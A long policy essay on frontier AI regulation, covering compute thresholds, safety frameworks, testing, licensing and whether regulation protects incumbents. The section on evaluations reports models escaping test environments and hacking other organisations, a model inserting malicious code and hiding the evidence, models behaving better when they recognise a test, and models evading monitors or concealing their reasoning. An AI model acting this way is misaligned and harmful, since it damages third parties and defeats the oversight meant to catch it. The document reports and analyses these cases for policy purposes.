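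Hooker's account of the biological threshold also weakens the case for fixed compute thresholds. Soon after the executive order set it, one model exceeded it sixfold without appearing to be much more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid this lower threshold by keeping less than half of its training data biological. Hooker proposes replacing fixed thresholds with one that adjusts each year to the distribution of new models, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index.

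Hooker's complaint that governments had not said how to count operations is now partly out of date, because the Commission's guidelines answer many of those questions. The leaderboard comparisons are also weaker evidence than they look. They show that a large model can perform poorly and that small models improve, but the most capable models of the time could still have been large. A first filter still works if it catches a few harmless large models, but it fails when a dangerous model stays below the threshold, and three later developments make that more likely.

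### Reasoning at the time of use

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Such models tend to do better when they use more computation to answer, but this *inference compute* does not count towards any training threshold.

Producing one token takes about 2*N* operations, or 8 × 10^11 for the example model. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 8 × 10^14 operations, and one that follows 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as many. The second answer may solve a problem that the first could not, but the total that counts under the law is 3.6 × 10^25 in both cases. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing regime uses training computation as its trigger and none imposes a duty on inference.

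Heim and Koessler, like Hooker, cite an estimate that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's performance as much as multiplying its training computation by 5 to 20. At that rate, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, could perform like an unimproved one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's small reasoning models probably fell below 10^26 FLOP. One of them, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release.

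This also undermines Heim and Koessler's recommendation that regulators count only the main training run. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, and 14 percent in the largest case they considered relevant. By July 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put all later training at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected it to grow. European and New York legislators were right to include later training.

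The main argument for using compute as a filter is less affected. Developers use reasoning methods on their largest models too, so the most capable models still tend to exceed the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold set today. But a regulator can no longer learn much from the number of operations about how those models compare, or about how dangerous a smaller one might be.

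### Distillation

In *distillation*, a developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student", which learns to imitate the teacher's answers to a great many questions. The student can approach the teacher's ability in the areas those answers cover, and its training takes far less computation because the teacher has already done much of the learning. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how distillation could produce a model nearly as capable as its teacher but below the EU's compute threshold.

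Suppose the example model is the teacher and privately generates 1 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10^23 operations. A student with 30 billion parameters trains on these and 14 trillion other tokens, which takes another 2.7 × 10^24 operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total is 3.5 × 10^24, about a third of the threshold. The guidelines do not count the 3.6 × 10^25 operations that produced the teacher.

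The exclusion exists because a developer that uses another company's model to train its own may not know how much computation went into that model. But the Commission could still count the teacher model's computation when both models belong to the same developer, which would close the easiest loophole.

New York's original RAISE Act applied to distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation, according to JD Supra. The final version has no such clause, and neither does California's law. The regulator would still know of a company whose teacher model is covered, but the student model could escape the duties that apply to frontier models. In Europe, the Commission could impose similar duties on the student model by designating it.

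### Better algorithms and a fixed line

Developers also keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. If new methods halved the amount needed, matching the example model would take 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A second halving would reduce that to 9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler reply that these improvements come gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust. That was a fair answer in 2024, but AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this could make computation a poor guide to capability much sooner.

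At the same time, the computation used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold gradually covers models that are well behind the frontier. Regulators therefore have a reason to lower the threshold, because smaller models are becoming more capable, and a reason to raise it, because it covers too many ordinary models, and no single threshold can solve both problems.

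The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, which it can do without a new law. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of extreme risks, also supported a revision. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but the threshold was still 10^25 in September. Raising it would make sense only if the Commission were also ready to designate smaller models that turned out to be dangerous.

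### Regulating companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, propose *entity-based regulation*, in which the trigger is a company's size rather than its models, and the law covers the whole company. Their sample text applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and leave open which duties those developers should have.

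The main argument for a spending test is that companies change more slowly than models. The list of businesses able to spend $1 billion a year on AI is short and fairly stable, and a legislator can understand a budget more easily than a dispute over whether a failed training run counts toward a compute threshold. A spending test would also cover a distilled model or a reasoning model, however little computation went into training it, as long as its developer spent enough on AI.

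Some dangers also come from the organisation developing the AI. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or hire someone who sabotages its security. It might run hundreds of small models together, or use a powerful model internally without releasing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of something they do elsewhere in the business. Medicines are better suited to product-by-product approval, because a drug does not usually change after it leaves the factory.

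They also explain that a law should not apply only to models that tests have shown to be dangerous, because developers would then have a reason to avoid testing. This supports compute thresholds as well as spending thresholds, since a developer cannot escape either by not testing.

A spending test also has gaps. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $1 billion would pay for the computing in about 14 training runs of 10^26 operations, so a company could train a model above California's compute threshold and stay far below the proposed spending threshold. The sample definition of AI research is also vague. It depends partly on whether a developer aims for reasoning comparable to a typical human's, which is harder to establish than the number of chips it rented.

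California and New York already combine the two approaches, using training compute to identify which developers to regulate and revenue to determine how much each must do. Replacing revenue with research spending would cover well-funded start-ups with no sales, but not a small company that distilled a dangerous model cheaply. The EU could reach that company by designating its model as a systemic risk, but the Commission would first have to find the model, because developers that stay below 10^25 floating-point operations have no duty to notify the Commission.

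## Evaluations, safety frameworks and licences

A compute threshold gives a regulator a list of models worth examining. Someone still has to find out what each model can do, choose its safeguards and decide whether it can be released. In the United States, the developer makes nearly all of these decisions under a safety framework it wrote itself. Europe and California now require the largest developers to have such a framework, and supporters of licensing want the government to make the final decision on release.

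### How OpenAI rated Astra

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. In cybersecurity, one criterion for Critical is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, because the model could do damage or be stolen before release.

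Evaluators begin with automated tests that they can repeat easily, and experts examine the model for longer if the results come close to a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards, executives decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

The evidence is often ambiguous. Developers describe a model's tests and safeguards in a *system card*. In the July 2025 card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was the company's High threshold. It still applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

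The result for Astra, a newer model, was clearer. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that Astra, then unreleased, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under OpenAI's framework. A month earlier, other OpenAI models had broken out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer while it added safeguards. It made its test environments harder to escape and more closely monitored models' actions and their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before answering.

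OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name, most recently GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A Critical rating should delay a model's release only until the company judges its safeguards sufficient. The pause is good evidence that a framework can restrain a company when a test result is alarming. But OpenAI itself defined the threshold, rated the model and decided when to continue, and no US statute required anyone else to agree.

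### What a clean result is worth

Tests can give strong evidence that a model has a dangerous ability but much weaker evidence that it is safe, partly for statistical reasons. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 clean trials, the rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a model that people use a million times a day would misbehave about 3,000 times a day.

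Even that calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test with internet access and its cyber safeguards switched off. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, recounts that the model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then hide the evidence. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model did not attack less often, although it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A regulator therefore cannot rely on a model's answers to predict how it will behave.

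Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone does not show whether better training made them safer or they behaved well because they recognised a test.

Evaluators have tried to get around this problem by reading a model's chain of thought, which may reveal that it suspects a test or plans to deceive. This method is becoming less reliable. The UK institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated environments, recent models also more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning. In November, OpenAI researchers found that the ability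 to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If that continues, the closer monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August will reveal less about each new generation of models.

Testing can also cause harm. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. MacCarthy describes a similar failure at Meta. An outside testing company had set up an environment wrongly, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got out and altered another company's internal systems. Meta released the model on 9 July and disclosed the breach on 5 August, so customers had been using the model for almost four weeks before they could learn of the breach.

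Tests can justify stopping a model that fails, but passing them cannot prove that a model is safe, so a regulator also needs to know about incidents and what happens inside the company before release.

### What Europe and California make binding

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the European Commission to explain in more detail how developers can meet these requirements. It was published in July 2025. Developers can choose to sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that refuse, as Meta did that summer, must show compliance in another way.

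Signatories to the Code's safety chapter must write a framework that divides each major risk into tiers with measurable criteria, and must state which level of risk they will accept. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory may not go ahead. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators and must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, usually before release.

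The developer still proposes the thresholds, but a public authority can now question them. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it changes the framework significantly, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. When it releases a frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must describe how much it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't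 have to use any.

SB 53 also covers some activity before release, by requiring large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report such dangers.

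Under SB 53, California cannot block a model, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026, according to the Bloomberg report that Kahn summarises. At that rate the company earns $1 million in about eight minutes, whereas 3 percent of a year's revenue would be nearly $2 billion. The penalty may still deter a company that cares about its reputation, and lawyers in other cases could use a breach as evidence. But a developer can comply with the law by publishing a weak framework and following it.

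### What the White House accord asks

At the federal level, the companies have so far made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its title from the Trump administration's name for AI. According to Mascellino, the signatories should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and have an internal team check that these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

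The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the first board review by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

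President Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Breaking the promises might still have legal consequences, because the FTC can treat a company's false public statements as deception, as it did with Everalbum's assurances about face recognition. But the accord's main terms are so vague that the FTC would struggle to prove a breach.

### Thresholds and auditors of the company's own choosing

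The antitrust camp thinks the accord repeats a familiar mistake. In 2023 the AI Now Institute warned that audits could entrench the largest technology companies and draw attention away from structural remedies. It also complained that government testing institutes worked too closely with the companies, and that complaint applies more strongly to a system in which a developer writes the thresholds, tests its own model against them and pays the auditor who checks the result.

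OpenAI's framework gives the critics a specific reason for concern because it allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. But the company itself would decide whether a competitor's conduct justified a lower standard, at a time when it was losing customers because of the higher one.

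The accord's rules on auditors are even less detailed. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree a scope that left out the largest risks. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord's terms clearly leave these points undefined.

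There is experimental evidence that the choice of auditor matters. In a two-year trial published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Measuring smoke is much simpler than evaluating a frontier model, but the standards for AI are vaguer, which gives auditors even more room to please their clients.

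It was reasonable to let developers write the first drafts of the thresholds, because they know their models best and in 2023 no government had the staff to write a usable threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those reasons do not justify letting developers choose their own auditors. A regulator could choose them now, by assigning auditors from an approved list and charging developers a fee to pay them.

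Amodei's proposals would only partly secure evaluators' independence. Under the plan he published with Anthropic in June 2026, governments and industry would set standards for evaluators, but each developer would still hire its own. Amodei also wants *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They would be harder to mislead than an auditor who sees only what the company sends, though their independence would again depend on who could dismiss them.

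### From licences to a power to block

Licensing would take the decision to release a model away from its developer. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out a fuller plan in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They gave three reasons for regulating frontier models separately: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly through theft or publication.

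Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments build up their control in stages. Experts would first develop safety standards, and developers would have to register and report on their models so that officials knew what was being developed. A regulator would then enforce the standards. For the riskiest models, the government might require a licence for release and perhaps for development. They recognised that such a regime could slow innovation and be open to regulatory capture, and they presented licensing as one of several means of enforcement.

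Amodei's June plan for mandatory testing is close to licensing, except that a developer could release a tested model without waiting for government approval. The government would have to step in to block a release, and it could also reverse one. Either a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing. Fines would be tied to a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

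Tests are better at revealing danger than at proving safety, so a power to block models fits the evidence better than a licence that certifies them as safe. But under a power to block, a dangerous model goes on sale by default if no test reveals the danger. Amodei allows that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and that governments might then need stronger measures.

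Axios said in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that the June plan went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. By the autumn Amodei wanted more, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since the summer and that developers had to slow down so that work on risks could keep up. In November he set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

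Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and could no longer wait until they planned to sell it. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, through a defined procedure meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Covering training and internal use is sensible after a summer in which several models caused damage during tests.

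The November plan would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, Amodei suggests, before using a much stronger model to build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, too fast for anyone to check each generation. Engineers could keep using older models in the meantime, so development would slow but not stop. A regulator could hardly enforce the wait from outside, because the forbidden use would take place on the company's own computers. Embedded evaluators would be the obvious people to check compliance.

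Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay illustrates the case for a law, because a company that waits alone falls behind those that don't.

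Some critics think even this is too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful management can make much stronger systems safe and considers Anthropic's own best practices "woefully inadequate". But Mowshowitz supports Amodei on two points that matter to the antitrust camp: that states should remain free to pass stricter laws, and that companies that comply with safety regulation should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

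The regimes differ most in who can stop a release.

| Regime | Who tests the model | Who can stop its release |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | The developer |
| White House accord | The developer; an outside auditor reviews its controls | The developer |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, normally with outside evaluators; the Commission may also test | The developer; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
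| Amodei's November 2026 plan | A public agency or an organisation it licenses | The government, which could also stop training and internal use |
| Full licensing | The regulator or an approved tester | The regulator, by withholding permission |

### A "DMV for AI"

David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, calls proposals like Amodei's "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long waits. Kahn reports that Sacks predicts long queues for tests and approval, and expects the limits to put the United States at a disadvantage to China, which would not accept them. Sacks also accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture.

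The length of the queue would depend on how many models need testing and how many teams can test them. Kumar and Manning's moving threshold would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year. If each test took six weeks, one team could complete eight or nine a year, and two teams could barely keep up. Developers often release models at about the same time, though, so two teams would soon have a backlog. Three would leave some slack at little expense to a government, but Sacks is right that an understaffed agency would delay everyone.

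One proposed framework would set a deadline to keep the evaluation queue from delaying releases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, would have to evaluate each frontier model, but the developer could release it if CAISI did not finish in time. CAISI could not block a model whatever it found. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. It adds that with roughly five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It would be better to let CAISI extend the deadline once, for a stated reason, if early results were worrying.

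Kahn replies to Sacks that regulated industries can thrive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they must meet more rules than AI labs do under federal law. This comparison counters the claim that regulation destroys competition, but not the complaint about delay, because restaurants don't need a government test for every new dish.

On China, Kahn points out that Beijing already has stricter rules than Washington on labelling AI-generated content. Those rules do little to slow a developer, so the comparison is weak. Amodei's better answer is to combine domestic regulation with tighter export controls on chips, a block on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, and stronger protection against theft. If those measures preserved an American lead of several months, a six-week test would use up only part of it. Sacks's objection has more force against the proposed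 wait of 60 to 90 days, which would apply to each much stronger model.

### Blocking a model without a licensing law

The US government has already blocked a frontier model, using powers that Congress did not design for this. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. The department's short-lived export-control order in June went further and barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

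Export controls let the department act quickly, without waiting for a new statute, and Anthropic had to comply. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law in this area, exempts most decisions from the usual public notice requirements and from ordinary court review of agency action. Officials could therefore act without publishing a threshold, a test result or a standard that Anthropic could meet to regain access. By contrast, the power to block that Amodei proposes would be limited to four kinds of risk and include protection against political favouritism.

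The order was also poorly matched to the danger. It restricted access by nationality, so an American criminal could keep using Fable while a British hospital lost it. Nationality might be a reasonable test if the main concern were foreign spies, but it has little to do with whether a model might escape its developer's control. The British government responded to the order by assessing how losing American frontier models would harm the country's economy and security, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn summarises.

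The threat of another order now backs the administration's pre-release review of new models. MacCarthy calls the programme "voluntary in name only", because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or another intervention. Little is public about how the programme works, though it apparently excludes open-weight models. The United States therefore has some of the force of a licensing system without published criteria or a clear right of appeal. Opponents of a licensing agency also have reason to worry about this, because unpublished rules make it hard for companies to plan.

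The June order may also have discouraged honesty about risk. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a Financial Times count of words in company statements, social media posts and articles. In 2026, about 5 in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. Some technologists blamed the ban on Anthropic's warnings. The count does not prove them right, since officials may have acted on what Mythos could do. But other developers could easily conclude that publishing an alarming test result invites a ban, and every safety framework depends on developers looking for such results and reporting them. A law requiring the same tests of every frontier developer would weaken the incentive to keep quiet, because a company could not avoid scrutiny by doing so.

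## Whether regulation protects incumbents

A law that requires the same tests of every frontier developer costs each of them a similar amount, and the largest can most easily afford it. Tim Wu, a law professor who helped design President Biden's antitrust policy, warned of this in a New York Times opinion piece, reprinted in the Star Tribune as *How much regulation of AI is too much?* (2023). He argued that established companies can hire the lawyers and experts needed to follow complicated rules, while start-ups usually can't. In his view, the strictest regulation would leave only Google, Microsoft, Apple and their closest partners in the market. He suspected it was no coincidence that those companies and their partners were the strongest advocates of regulation.

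Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, echoed Sam Altman's call for a licensing agency, as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts. Tim Wu called licensing regimes "the death of competition in most places they operate" in a Washington Post interview that Data Center Knowledge republished. He also opposed a new AI agency and preferred enforcing existing laws against fraud and deception.

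Wu's argument about competition doesn't depend on the parts of his case that have aged badly. He thought language models might turn out to be "the Hula Hoop of the AI age" and treated catastrophic risks as speculation. Even a necessary rule can protect incumbents. It can impose costs that large companies can bear more easily, make everyone wait for permission that insiders get more easily, or adopt standards that incumbents helped write.

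### A fixed cost and a growing company

Suppose complying with a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year. A developer with $68 billion in yearly revenue, slightly above Anthropic's rate in August 2026, would spend about 0.015 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million in yearly revenue would spend half of its revenue.

A size threshold changes this result. Under the $500 million revenue test in California and New York, the start-up would pay nothing for the fuller duties, while the large developer would pay as before. The problem shifts to a company about to cross the threshold, whose cost for those duties would rise from zero at $499 million in revenue to $10 million at $501 million. If it makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it would need another $50 million in sales to recover that cost, so it would make more profit just below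 the threshold than with revenue between $500 million and $550 million.

Such a company might delay a product or sell itself to a larger developer that already has compliance staff and would pay little extra to comply. A sale would remove a growing rival from the market. The threshold would matter little to fast-growing companies. Anthropic's revenue rate rose more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, according to the Bloomberg report that Kahn summarises, and a start-up growing at that pace would go from $500 million to $550 million in about two weeks.

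Legislators could make the cost rise gradually with revenue by refunding part of it. In the last column of the table, a company pays 2 percent of its revenue above $500 million, up to the full $10 million.

| Yearly revenue | Cost with no exemption (share of revenue) | Exempt up to $500 million | Exempt, then phased in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| $499 million | 2.0% | 0 | 0 |
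| $501 million | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.004% |
| $1 billion | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| $68 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% | 0.015% |

Comparing compliance costs with revenue also exaggerates the burden on a start-up that trains frontier models with investors' money. At Heim and Koessler's prices, one training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million in computing, so a company that reaches the American compute threshold has already raised several times the cost of compliance. In Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, an economist at a US think tank said that regulation could hardly be what keeps newcomers out when a single training run costs a billion dollars. A $10 million compliance cost would add 1 percent to that. Computing is therefore a far higher barrier than compliance at the frontier, but compliance costs matter more for companies that build smaller models,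 if a law covers them.

### Waiting for permission

Delay also costs money. During a six-week government test, a large developer can keep selling its existing models, while a start-up with one product and expenses of $4 million a month would spend about $5.5 million before its first sale.

Large developers are also better prepared for certification. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder.

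Contacts matter most when officials decide case by case. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that during the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, Amazon took its concerns to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who already knew about the release of Mythos because large banks planned to use it. Few start-ups could have taken their concerns to him. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that a month later, Representative Josh Gottheimer complained of "far too much confusion" about the White House's vetting, while Altman, whose company had just announced the wide release of GPT-5.6, called it "a very productive process". Both could be right, since an informal process can work well for a company with easy access to officials.

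### Who knows enough to write the standard

Legislators who want to regulate a new technology need expert advice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that they tend to get it from the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests in what the rules say. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture need not involve corruption, since an honest official may defer to a company's engineers simply because nobody else has worked on the system.

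A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to disputing a military strategy with the military, which knows the statistics better and can always produce more. The staffer also suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would save them from new spending and force competitors to adopt the same practices.

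A rule can protect incumbents without being strict. Suppose a standard requires an internal safety group, a board committee and round-the-clock monitoring. A company that already has all three pays nothing more, while a small competitor must build them even if it could make its model equally safe in a simpler way.

This is a good reason to be wary of the plan that Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. He proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The industry would fund it and the federal government would oversee it. It would begin with voluntary reviews and might later control access to the market. David Sacks called the idea a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). Some safety campaigners also worry about who writes the rules. Connor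 Leahy of ControlAI, who wants the government to have authority over AI, told Axios that "regulation should never come from industry".

Amodei's plan for a federal agency is less exposed to this problem, because the government would make the final decision. But the agency would still need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it would regulate.

### The charge in 2026 and the labs' reply

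Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported. He also held the company mainly responsible for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

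Other writers also argued in 2026 that regulation would protect incumbents. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that a ten-person start-up could not cope with the compliance rules Amodei wants. Miller compared them to letting the makers of original drugs design the approval process for generics. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, claimed that Anthropic needed to keep its "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue kept accelerating. Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

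According to Kahn, Amodei replied to such criticism in August 2026 by saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the laws Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models. Amodei also said that whether regulation entrenches large companies depends on what it requires.

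The exemptions are a good answer to Miller's example, because a ten-person start-up is very unlikely to have $500 million in revenue. They offer less protection to the companies most likely to challenge the leaders, since a newcomer with $600 million in revenue and a frontier model would owe the same duties as Google.

According to Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them the burden of regulation. Frazier doesn't say how the burden reaches them, but it could plausibly come through customers. A bank that buys AI from a large developer with published safety tests may demand the same tests from its other AI suppliers.

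Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can also be self-serving. In a 2023 letter quoted by Axios, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others complained that the reporting rules in Biden's executive order threatened "the next generation of AI innovation". Meta was itself an incumbent, and Andreessen Horowitz and Sacks both invest in technology companies. Each side stands to gain from its own position, so the companies' lobbying is better evidence than their claims about each other's motives.

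### What the large developers lobbied for

The economist George Stigler set out the original theory of capture in 1971, arguing that incumbents seek strict rules to keep others out. Later researchers added cases in which companies weaken the rules or their enforcement. Wei and colleagues therefore define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a rule that benefits a large company is not capture if it also serves the public.

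One study drew on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, mostly in the United States. The researchers invited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of those three experts thought companies were not yet trying to build barriers to competition because they had yet to make money from their products, a reason that no longer applies.

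In 15 of the interviews, experts named *agenda-setting*, in which companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. For example, voluntary commitments can become the starting point for a law. The sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of experts' concerns than of how often companies succeed. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy.

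Industry had the most access to policymakers. According to figures Wei and colleagues collected, the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them. In Europe, senior members of the Commission held 77 percent of their registered meetings on AI that year with industry. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

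Much of this effort went into weakening rules. OpenAI lobbied to keep its GPT models out of the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, according to *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong. European experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had also tried to raise the Act's compute thresholds and widen its exemption for open-source models. Newcomers lobbied too, including Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the start-up Mistral and sought a provision that would have exempted the company.

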